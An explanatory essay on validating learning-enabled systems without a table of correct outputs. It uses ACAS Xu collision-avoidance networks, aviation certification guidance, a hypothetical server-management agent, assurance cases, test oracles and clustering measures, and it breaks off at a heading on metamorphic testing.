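# Validating adaptive AI systems without a table of correct outputs, and the limits of human supervision

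## How rule-based and learning systems differ for someone who must validate them

Validation is the work of showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Verification is a narrower job: showing that the system meets its written specification. A program can meet its specification to the letter and still be useless, because whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the users. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, repeat an older pair of slogans for the distinction: verification is about building the system right, validation about building the right system. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data they hold back while tuning a model. That is a separate use of the word.)

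Software engineers have long relied on an input-output table to check their systems, a list written in advance that gives the correct output for every input or class of inputs. The tester feeds in an input, looks up the answer and compares. Most artificial intelligence systems have no such table. Nobody can list the correct response to every photograph or typed request, which is usually why someone trained a system for the task. Validators then have to find other evidence. Many organisations instead assign a person to catch the mistakes, which raises the questions of how many people that takes and how many mistakes they catch.

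A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote and can read, while a learning system gets its behaviour from data or feedback. In a neural network, the most common kind of learning system, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples.

### Checking a program against its table

Suppose a company wants a small program that keeps its servers' disks from filling up. The program must delete the temporary files when a disk is more than 90% full, and must also page an engineer when the disk is more than 97% full. The disk gauge reports whole percentages.

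An engineer first traces each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement. This exposes requirements that haven't been implemented and code that no requirement calls for. The engineer then groups the 101 possible readings into the three classes set by the two thresholds (0 to 90, 91 to 97, and 98 to 100). The program should treat all readings within a class alike, so the table needs three rows: do nothing, delete, and delete and page. The tester also tries the edges, 90, 91, 97 and 98, because mistakes are common there. If the programmer typed "at least 90" instead of "more than 90", the program would fail only at a reading of 90, and tests at 40 and 95 would both pass. A careful tester adds readings that should never occur, such as 101 or no reading at all.

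Knauf and colleagues express this in set notation. Let $I$ be the set of inputs and $O$ the set of outputs. The desired behaviour is a relation $R \subseteq I \times O$, the set of correct input-output pairs, and the system's actual behaviour is another relation, $S \subseteq I \times O$. Validation compares $S$ with $R$. Their procedure generates a nearly exhaustive set of test cases, then prunes it using two facts about the rules: which outputs depend on which inputs, and the critical values at which an input triggers an output. In the disk program, those values are 90 and 97.

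Knauf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write down $R$ for an expert system, a program that encodes specialists' judgement as rules. They use a panel of experts instead. The experts and the program all solve the test cases, and the experts then rate all the answers, shuffled and anonymised, with each rating weighted by the rater's estimated competence on that case. The missing table is therefore an older problem than machine learning. But when the rules are readable, a bad rating can be traced to a specific rule that someone can fix. Each rule receives a score, the average over the test cases that used it, and if some human answer was rated higher than the program's, the method declares the rule "guilty" and rewrites it.

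### Why the table runs out

Ten sensors with 100 possible readings each give $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ combinations. A test rig that tried a million per second would take about three million years to test them all.

A tester can reduce the number of cases by grouping readings that the program handles identically. If each of the ten sensors has two thresholds, as the disk gauge does, each has three classes of reading. That gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which a computer can test quickly. If the code also shows that each sensor drives its own output and none of them interact, thirty cases cover the classes. Both reductions depend on someone reading the program and seeing, for example, that it handles a reading of 41 exactly as it handles 57.

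Pictures and language have far more possible inputs. There are $256^{10{,}000}$ possible greyscale images 100 pixels square with 256 shades per pixel, a number about 24,000 digits long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words. Nearly all of these images and strings are visual static or gibberish, but no short rule separates out the sensible ones, and even those are too many to list.

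Large rule-based programs cannot be tested exhaustively either. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a complex program's response depends on its internal state, which depends on everything that has happened to it so far, so a test suite covers only a small part of the possible situations. Their example is Remote Agent, software that NASA put in control of its Deep Space One probe. The software froze in flight after a year of extensive testing. Analysis showed that two parts of the program running side by side had each ended up waiting because of a coincidence of timing that had never occurred in the tests. NASA reactivated the software two days later.

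Readable code also lets validators reason about cases they have not tested. A static analyser inspects source code without running it, and can guarantee that certain lines are free of errors such as division by zero. A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of the program can reach, and returns a worked counterexample if it finds a violation. Both methods take substantial effort. Menzies and Pecheur describe how static analysers can produce so many false warnings that real errors are hard to find, and how the number of states in a model can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Analysts then simplify the model, sometimes removing details that matter.

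### What changes when nobody wrote the rules

A neural network also has code, but the code is uninformative because every network of the same design runs the same multiplications, additions and cut-offs. The weights determine its behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain how this affects the established methods for aircraft software. The intended behaviour emerges from training data instead of a list of "shall" statements. Humans can't interpret the weights by reading them, so engineers can make few direct links between requirements and what implements them. Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, becomes useless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

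Grouping inputs into classes fails for a related reason. In a very common network design, each unit, called a ReLU, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input, and the network computes a single linear formula for all inputs that share the same on/off pattern. These patterns are the closest thing a network has to the three classes of the disk program. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ of them, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and the boundaries between them need not match any distinction in the requirements. A tester who tries one photograph of a stop sign therefore can't assume that the network will treat the next one the same way. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that slight changes to an input can turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one.

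Validation also depends on whether a learning system's weights change after release. A frozen system's weights do not, so a test result from March still describes the system in June. A continually learning system keeps changing while in use, and its March results may be out of date by June. Safety assurance generally assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it goes into operation. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) trace the problem to this assumption. The FAA now distinguishes "learned" (frozen) AI from "learning" AI and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, will begin its approvals with learned systems.

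### ACAS X, a learning system that did have a table

Aircraft collision avoidance offers an unusually clean comparison, because engineers built the same decision logic both as a table and as a neural network. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft (the "intruder") and advise a manoeuvre. The family includes ACAS Xa, which advises large crewed aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft. Published work on ACAS Xu mostly concerns its advice to turn left or right.

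Nobody typed in the table's entries by hand. The designers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The reward penalises near collisions, and also needless alerts and changes of mind. A computer then works out a score $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the update, which starts with all scores at zero and repeats:

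$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Each score is the immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterward, with later rewards shrunk by the factor $\gamma$. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compare the size of the ACAS Xu table with that of a neural network trained on it. Seven variables describe an encounter, including the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and the previous advisory. The system can give five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The raw table took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million grid points with five scores each. This still took over 2 GB,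 but the older certified computers on board would need something below about 120 MB. The neural network took 2.4 MB. Katz and colleagues give similar figures for a later version, in which 45 small networks totalling less than 3 MB replace the 2 GB table.

Julian and colleagues compared the network with the table at every grid point and found that its preferred advisory differed at 2.02% of them, or roughly 2.4 million points. Yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters the network did better than the table, with a near-collision probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-4}$ against $1.55 \times 10^{-4}$. Real encounters fall between grid points, where the table uses its nearest entry and the network interpolates smoothly. When the table was revised, the first array of 45 small networks was less safe than the table, and it became roughly as safe only after changes to the training. Still, some departures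 from the table were improvements, which is a problem if the table is supposed to define correctness. Agreement with the table is a matter of verification, and it cannot show whether the table itself keeps aircraft apart, which is a question for validation.

Simulations leave gaps between the encounters they sample, so Katz and colleagues went after proofs. Their program, Reluplex, takes a network and a property, for instance "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn", and searches for an input that breaks it. It treats the network as a set of linear equations plus an on-or-off choice at each unit, and it puts off those choices for as long as it can, since settling all of them by brute force could mean $2^{300}$ separate problems. If the search ends with nothing found, no violating input exists anywhere in the stated range, between the grid points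 included. (The program used rounded arithmetic, so the guarantee falls a little short of a strict proof, as its developers acknowledge.)

They tried ten properties on the 45 networks, with mixed results:

- Two properties forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested.
- A property about distant, slow intruders held on 41 networks, after about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.
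- Another failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable: they tend to repeat the previous advisory, and the property had made no allowance for that. The fault lay in the specification.
- Of six properties that each concerned a single network, four held and one ran out of time. The last produced a counterexample, an input on which the network contradicted the table, and the team planned to retrain.

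These networks are very small. The general problem is NP-complete, which in practice means the worst-case effort grows very quickly with network size. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of such exact methods at a few thousand neurons.

A more basic limitation is that all ten properties concern single outputs, and Julian and Kochenderfer call checks of this sort "only sanity checks". A pilot cares whether two aircraft, turning under a series of advisories, ever come too close. For two simplified open-source systems modelled on ACAS X, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that this cannot happen if the aircraft accelerate and turn within stated limits. With looser limits, the guarantee no longer held. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether collisions could occur with the ACAS Xu prototype networks. They started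 from collision states, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and computed backwards in one-second steps to see which earlier states could lead there. They found collisions even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, make the most thorough use of the table, again on simplified open-source systems. They train small networks, run them at every grid point and store each point a network gets wrong in a small lookup table, which the finished system consults first. The networks alone matched 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, both systems match every point by construction, in 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes respectively. The guarantee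 covers only the grid points, and the system rounds every real reading to the nearest one. The grids also greatly simplify real flying, since the horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

Christensen and colleagues deliberately train and test on the same data. This would ordinarily be a serious mistake, because it reveals nothing about new inputs, but their table already covers the whole input space, so there are no new inputs and the job is to compress a known function. Without the table, that justification no longer holds, and nobody could compute the 2.02% or know which errors to store. Some of the other evidence would still be available, because a person can write down a property like the strong right turn without any table, and a near collision is easy to define and count in simulation. But such checks catch only the failures that someone thought to describe.

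### Inputs that nobody foresaw

Because the ACAS X table fixes the range of inputs in advance, it also obscures the problem of inputs outside that range. When a rule-based program receives an input its programmers didn't anticipate, it runs a default branch, prints an error or perhaps crashes, and someone can find out which by reading the code. A neural network has no default branch unless engineers add one. If an ACAS Xu network receives a speed far beyond anything in its training data, it still computes five scores, and one of them still ranks best.

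Suppose a software agent runs a company's servers. It reads logs and alerts, and it can restart machines, move data and delete files. Its developers trained it on records of past incidents, and one night a fault occurs that resembles none of them. Whoever validates this agent has two tasks that the disk program's tester could mostly settle by reading the rules. The first is to show that the agent, or a monitor beside it, recognises unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs, meaning those unlike the inputs the agent was trained and tested on. This is easier if the developers have stated an operating domain, the range of conditions in which they claim the system works. The second is to show that the agent's response is acceptable even though nobody wrote down the right answer. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other, since an agent might correctly flag a strange alert and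 then wipe the wrong disk.

For the response, the usual proposal is to involve a person in one of two common ways. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. If the system tried to delete files on the company's servers, an engineer in the loop would review the deletion before it ran, while an engineer on the loop would see it as it happened.

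## Stating the claim to be tested when inputs cannot be listed

Without an input-output table, a validator has to describe more generally which inputs matter and which outputs are acceptable. The claim has four parts: an operating domain, properties that must hold for every input in the domain, a tolerated failure rate, and the behaviour required outside the domain.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has fewer than one accident per million hours when driving in daylight on major highways. This claim includes a rate and a domain, but a tester couldn't use it yet because it doesn't settle whether a scraped mirror counts as an accident, or what the car should do if the sun sets before the next exit.

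### The example agent

The software agent that runs a company's servers needs some numbers before anyone can state a claim about it. The agent is invented, and so are these figures:

- The agent takes 20,000 actions a day.
- A person needs 90 seconds to judge one action carefully.
- The owner tolerates one harmful action in 100,000.
- The agent's first version in fact produces one harmful action in 1,000.

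The first version therefore causes harm 20 times a day, while the owner tolerates 0.2 harmful actions a day, or one every five days. (A real validator would not know the true rate and would have to estimate it.)

Suppose the owner releases this version anyway and relies on supervision to stop its mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of actions that would be harmful if nobody intervened, $q$ the share the owner tolerates, and $c$ the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that the supervision stops. A share $p(1-c)$ gets through, and this must not exceed $q$. So

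$$c \ge 1 - \frac{q}{p} = 1 - \frac{1/100{,}000}{1/1{,}000} = 0.99$$

Supervision would have to stop 99% of harmful actions. If the developers first made the agent attempt a tenth as many, stopping 90% of them would be enough.

### Describing the operating domain

Vehicle engineers call the operating domain an "operational design domain" and describe it by conditions such as weather, place, time of day and road type. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, describes a simpler case from the research programme Confiance.AI, a model that detects weld defects in photographs. Experts set limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (between −30 and +30 degrees) and the part's displacement in the picture (up to 5 millimetres). Anyone can measure these three quantities to tell whether a photograph lies inside the domain.

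However, all three limits concern how the camera takes the picture, so a photograph of a weld in an unfamiliar alloy could satisfy all of them. Developers can easily define a domain by whatever their instruments already record, or by the range of values in the data they collected. If the server agent's developers defined its domain as "the kinds of incident in our records", they would leave out any faults that engineers had fixed but never written up, which the agent would still encounter in use.

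The data can also have gaps within these ranges. If nearly all the weld photographs showed parts close to upright, the developers would know little about a dim photograph of a part turned by 30 degrees and shifted by 5 millimetres, although it lies inside the domain. One remedy is to divide each range into intervals and check that every combination of intervals contains data. Ten intervals for each of three conditions give 1,000 combinations, but twenty conditions give $10^{20}$, as many as in the ten-sensor example, where exhaustive testing was hopeless.

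### What EASA asks of an operating domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to deal with such gaps. According to Stefani et al. (2026), its guidelines require them to demonstrate the "completeness" of a learned component's domain before certification. In the second issue of the concept papers containing these guidelines, from March 2024, EASA cautions that the guidance is not yet definitive or detailed, and says it will serve as a basis for formal rules.

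EASA distinguishes the operating domain of the whole system from that of the learned component inside it. For a camera that helps pilots land, the system's domain might include "light fog", while the component's domain has to describe what light fog does to an image. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds little guidance on how to translate the first description into the second or trace it through to the neural network. If the translation is wrong, a developer could gather thorough evidence about images that differ from those the component will receive in operation.

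EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, names the operating domain among the proposal's main subjects. Under EASA's wider framework, which EASA (2026) summarised for a September conference of aviation regulators, developers must provide evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared domain. EASA suggests that regulators ask where the domain's boundaries lie, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for. The last question is useful because a list of minimum and maximum values seldom identifies unsuitable uses.

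The specifications remain a proposal. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper does not list that second proposal among its recent publications, but it does list a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to symbolic AI, and to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August.

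### Writing properties that someone can measure

A property limits which outputs are permitted without specifying one correct output for each input. Leahy and colleagues give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To check it, a tester has to consider how the car detects a pedestrian, decides what to do and brakes.

A car that never detects any pedestrians satisfies this rule as written. The rule should refer to pedestrians who are actually there, so the tester needs an independent way of knowing where they are, such as placing dummies at measured positions on a test track. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the general principle, which they credit to Michael Jackson, that requirements should describe the changes a system is to bring about in its environment.

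Other properties cannot be tested because nobody can measure them. People expect a human driver to behave reasonably, but Leahy and colleagues note that "reasonable" is hard to turn into a set of requirements. "The agent takes no unnecessary risks" has the same problem. "The agent never deletes the only copy of a customer's data" is better, because a short program can check for another copy before each deletion.

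A measurable property can still be wrong, like the one for ACAS Xu that made no allowance for repeated advisories.

### Setting a tolerated failure rate

A failure rate needs a definition of failure and a unit, such as actions, hours or miles. It also needs a stated mix of conditions, because a car that drives mostly on empty motorways will have a lower failure rate than the same car in a city.

The target failure rate depends on what people will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate of American drivers at a little over 10 per billion miles. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that self-driving cars ten times safer than human drivers would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and in his view even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the target should be 100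 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers.

A low average rate of harm can also conceal a high rate in one subgroup of actions. Suppose 400 of the server agent's 20,000 daily actions are deletions, and all the harm comes from them. The owner's limit of 0.2 harmful actions a day would then allow one harmful deletion in every 2,000. The agent would still meet its overall limit of one in 100,000, but only because the other 19,600 actions are harmless. The owner can set a separate limit for deletions, or use a property to forbid the worst ones.

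Leahy and colleagues add that checking a rate directly on the road would mean running unverified cars for a long time to gather the data. With conventional vehicles, engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole vehicle to meet its target. Leahy and colleagues expect that method to need changes for systems that interpret their surroundings and plan their own actions.

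### Deciding what happens outside the domain

A monitor can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. As Leahy and colleagues point out, the monitor alone can't determine whether the car should brake earlier in future, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Someone has to make that choice in advance and write it into the claim. "Stop and call a person" would be a bad rule for a car in the fast lane, or for the server agent when a disk will fill up in ten minutes.

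ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though no part has broken. A camera might work exactly as designed, for instance, and the software might still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. The standard sorts situations into four areas according to whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. With the server agent as the example, they look like this:

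| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: temporary files fill a disk, and the agent deletes them | Area 2: two alerts arrive in the wrong order, and the agent restarts the wrong machine |
| Unknown | Area 4: an alert nobody has tried, which the agent would handle correctly | Area 3: an alert nobody has tried, which would lead the agent to delete the wrong files |

Engineers reduce the known unsafe situations by changing the system or narrowing its domain. They reduce the unknown unsafe ones by searching for them, so that they can fix or exclude what they find. The disk program's tester had no unknown situations because the table was complete. A learning system always has some, and nobody can write a property about a situation they haven't thought of. Only the failure rate limits the harm from such situations inside the domain. Outside it, limiting the harm depends on the fallback,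 which works only if something detects that conditions have left the domain. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites the standard for a similar approach to AI agents, which is to define the domain, detect when the system leaves it, and trigger a safe fallback.

### The agent's claim in full

Here is a claim that the owner of the server agent could hand to a validator:

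1. The claim concerns version 1 of the agent, with its weights frozen, together with any person or program that reviews its actions.
2. The domain consists of the servers on the company's inventory, running the operating-system versions on an attached list and sending alerts from the listed monitoring tools, while no more than one data centre has lost power or its network connection.
3. Within the domain, the agent never deletes the only copy of a customer's data and never changes its own permissions.
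4. Within the domain, on the company's ordinary mix of work, no more than one in 100,000 of the actions that take effect is harmful. An action is harmful if it makes data or a service unavailable to someone who needs it, outside scheduled maintenance. The owner also receives separate counts for restarts, moves and deletions.
5. Outside the domain, the agent changes nothing and pages the on-call engineer within one minute.

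The first condition matters a great deal because version 1 alone exceeds the claimed failure rate by a factor of 100, but could meet it if supervision stopped 99% of harmful actions. An operating-system upgrade also takes a server outside the domain until someone revises the list and checks the agent again. The definition of harm is the least precise part of the claim. A program can detect whether a service went down, but a person may have to work out whether anyone needed it, which is partly why a careful judgement takes 90 seconds.

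### Assurance cases

An assurance case is an organised justification of a claim like this one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three elements: claims, which state properties of the system or its environment; evidence, which consists of observations, measurements or experiments; and an argument, which connects the two. Each step of the argument supports a broader claim with narrower claims or with evidence, up to a single top-level claim.

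For the fourth condition above, the argument might rest on two narrower claims: that no more than one in 1,000 of Version 1's actions is harmful, and that its reviewers miss no more than one in 100 of those harmful actions. Multiplying these rates gives one in 100,000. Engineers could test the first claim by judging a random sample of the agent's actions, and the second by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers stop.

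A sceptic could accept both measurements and still reject the conclusion. The engineers may have taken their sample in a quiet month, or the reviewers may have known about the test and paid closer attention than usual. The multiplication also assumes that the reviewers catch the agent's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. If the planted mistakes were crude and the real ones look plausible, the reviewers could catch 99% of the planted mistakes but far fewer of the real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong case should be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no remaining doubt would overturn its conclusion. The validator therefore has to answer each doubt with more evidence or weaken the claim.

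*Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a report from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A "warrant" is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim, and a "rebuttal" is a reason it might not. The report assigns probabilities to the evidence and to the warrants. If a validator is 95% sure that the engineers counted correctly and, independently, 80% sure that the month was typical, the argument holds with probability $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$. More careful counting could raise this to 0.80 at most, so a second sample from a busier month would be a better use of time. In a similar example, an expert distrusts a simulation that supports a claim, and the report calculates how much a physical test would be worth.

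### Whether validators must understand how the system works

Engineers disagree about whether an assurance case can rest on observed behaviour alone. Bloomfield and Rushby defend what they call the dependability perspective, which requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They argue for this partly because some industries need very low failure rates. A catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in $10^9$ hours. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support that figure, so most of the confidence has to come from understanding the design.

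Bloomfield and Rushby consider this level of understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they try to trust the learned component as little as possible. They surround it with "guards", simpler components that block unacceptable behaviour. A guard for the server agent could be a short program that blocks any attempt to delete the only copy of a customer's data. An engineer could verify it the same way as the disk program, without knowing why the agent tried to delete anything. Some guards are much harder to build. One that keeps a car from hitting cyclists has to detect cyclists, which probably takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that many systems also need some assurance of the learned components, an approach they call the trustworthiness perspective.

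The opposing view is that statistical evidence of behaviour can be enough. If testers randomly sample the conditions of use and can recognise failures, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how the system works internally. Doctors prescribe some drugs based on clinical trials although nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Similarly, simulated encounters produced an estimate of the ACAS Xu network's near-collision risk that nobody could have obtained by reading its weights. Readable code does not guarantee safety either, as the failure of NASA's Remote Agent showed.

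The statistical argument is most convincing when the tolerated rate is moderate and future conditions resemble the sample. The server agent takes 100,000 actions in five days, so its owner can collect relevant data quickly, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't observe $10^9$ hours before certification. But the sample provides little evidence about rare combinations, and random simulation can easily miss failures like the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found by searching backwards. Understanding also matters to pilots after a failure, and Halldale quotes their association, the ECA, as arguing that an AI system must then be open to scrutiny, which makes "black box" systems unsuitable.

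EASA's September paper bases the amount of evidence an AI tool needs on how much people rely on it. A tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. To avoid formal qualification for the server agent, the owner would need an independent check on each of its 20,000 daily actions.

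## Judging an output when no correct answer is on file

The server agent's claim allows one harmful action in 100,000. To test it, someone or something has to decide which actions did harm. In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. An input-output table is the simplest kind, but a formula, a second program or a person can also serve as one.

### The test-oracle problem

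In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if deciding whether its output is correct would take extraordinary effort. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) quotes her description of one such group, the programs that people write because they don't know the answer. For example, an engineer simulates how a new bridge will sway in a storm because she doesn't already have a list of the correct movements, so she can't check the program's output against one.

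Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by how outputs are judged. In 317 of them, the oracle is based on a formal specification. In another 245, it is based on other material, such as an earlier version of the program or records of its past runs. A further 76 rely on faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash, and the remaining 56 deal with the lack of an automatic oracle. Researchers have paid much less attention to judging outputs than to generating test inputs, according to the survey. Without an automatic oracle, generating more inputs leaves people with more outputs to judge.

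An oracle can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues define its errors against a hypothetical perfect oracle $G$, the ground truth. A real oracle $D$ is "sound" if every behaviour it accepts is correct, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and "complete" if it accepts every correct behaviour, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two errors misses (faulty outputs that pass) and false alarms (good outputs that fail). A validator needs to know both error rates, because an oracle can avoid all misses by rejecting everything, or all false alarms by accepting everything.

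Many useful oracles are partial, meaning they can judge some outputs but not others. A tester who doesn't know tomorrow's temperature can still reject a forecast of −400 °C.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised output"

Supervised machine learning uses examples labeled with correct answers, and unsupervised learning uses examples without labels. An unsupervised output in this sense might be a division of a shop's customers into groups that nobody defined beforehand. In ordinary speech, an unsupervised output is one that a system produces while nobody is watching.

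Training on labelled data and human review of outputs can each occur without the other. A network trained on labelled photographs of welds might inspect parts overnight with nobody present, while an analyst might review by hand every customer group produced by a method that used no labels.

Systems that learn without labels and systems that run without human supervision are hard to check for different reasons. Developers usually test a supervised-learning system on labelled examples that they held back from training. Without labels they can't do this, and often there is no single right answer. When a system runs unwatched, a right answer may well exist. For example, a server agent either deleted a file that someone needed or it didn't. But no one is there to notice, so the validator depends on automatic checks or on records that a person examines later, and those records may not include the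 deleted file's contents.

### Clustering

Clustering is the commonest kind of unsupervised learning. A clustering method takes the distances between items and sorts the items into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can satisfy three plausible conditions at once:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as in converting miles to kilometres, leaves the groups unchanged.
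- Richness: every possible grouping of the items results from some set of distances.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency conflict. By richness, some set of distances $A$ makes the method put every item in its own group, and another set $B$ makes it put all the items in one group. If we multiply the distances in $B$ by a number large enough that each exceeds the matching distance in $A$, the method must still return one group, by scale invariance. But changing $A$ to these new distances only moves separate groups further apart, so by consistency the method must also keep every item in its own group, which is a contradiction.

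Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the contradiction comes mostly from how Kleinberg stated consistency. They give the example of six good groups that shift, in ways the condition permits, until three larger groups describe the data better. A sensible method would then switch to three, which the condition forbids. They instead apply the conditions to a quality measure, a formula that scores any given grouping. Consistency then requires only that the original grouping's score doesn't get worse, and another grouping may score higher. They prove that some measures satisfy all three conditions in this form, along with a fourth that prevents a measure from treating particular items specially.

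A validator can therefore score a clustering without contradiction, but the score may not settle much. Suppose six alerts arrive at minutes 0, 1, 5, 6, 20 and 21, and the server agent has to group them into incidents. A common measure is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. The point's score is

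$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 if the point fits its group much better than any other. With three groups, {0, 1}, {5, 6} and {20, 21}, the alert at minute 0 has $a = 1$ and $b = 5.5$, so $s \approx 0.818$. With two groups, {0, 1, 5, 6} and {20, 21}, it has $a = 4$ and $b = 20.5$, so $s \approx 0.805$. Over all six alerts, the mean is about 0.843 for three groups and 0.838 for two.

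That difference is too small to decide anything. If the last two alerts had arrived one minute later, at 21 and 22, two groups would have scored better, with 0.847 against 0.844 for three, even though the first four alerts were unchanged. Two groups already score better for the original times on Ackerman and Ben-David's own measure, Relative Margin. It picks a central point in each group, divides every other point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. Lower is better, and two groups score 0.143 against 0.154 for three.

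A grouping has to be judged by its intended use. If the first four alerts come from one failing disk and a backup job that retried five minutes later, an engineer who wants one page per problem needs two groups, while someone counting backup runs needs the retries kept separate. Whissell and Clarke, in *Classification-Based Clustering Evaluation*, accept human assessment for a specific application as a reasonable gold standard, but add that it is often impractical and that many of the automatic measures people use instead lack generality.

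### Checking properties of an output

When a right answer exists but isn't on file, a tester can still check whether the output meets a requirement, such as the rule that the server agent must not delete the only copy of a customer's data. If the check is correct, a failure proves the output is wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that the output is right, since the agent could delete the wrong file and still pass because a backup existed.

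Someone also has to think of the properties. Barr and colleagues describe a tool called Daikon that proposes them automatically. It starts with a large collection of candidate properties, checks them against a program's runs on many inputs, and discards any that a run violates. The remaining properties describe what the program did, which may differ from what it should do. If the server agent never happened to restart a machine on a Sunday during the recorded runs, "no restarts on Sundays" would remain. If it always restarted one machine too many, the tool could propose that as a rule too.

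People can review the proposals, with mixed success. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues report, Daikon inferred properties from a set of Java programs, and people misclassified half of the incorrect properties.

### Comparing the output with a second system's

Another option is to have a separate team write a second program for the same task, perhaps in a different language, and compare the outputs. Barr and colleagues trace this idea, the pseudo-oracle, to Davis and Weyuker. Safety engineers extend it by running several programs side by side and applying a voting rule to their outputs. With $k$ programs, the rule accepts the most common output if at least $t$ of them produced it.

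The benefit of running several programs depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose three programs each get 1% of inputs wrong, independently of one another. Two or more will be wrong on only about 0.03% of inputs. But if half of each program's errors come from inputs that all three get wrong, the figure is at least 0.5%, more than fifteen times as high. Learning systems are especially prone to shared errors because developers often train them on the same data. Three networks of different designs may all fail on photographs taken in snow if the training set contained none.

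If the specification permits only one answer, a disagreement shows that at least one of the answers violates it, but not which one. For ACAS Xu, comparing the network with the table showed where they disagreed, but it took simulated encounters to show that the network was slightly safer overall. Many tasks also permit several good answers. One server agent might restart an overloaded machine while another moves its work elsewhere, and both could be right.

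### Metamorphic testing

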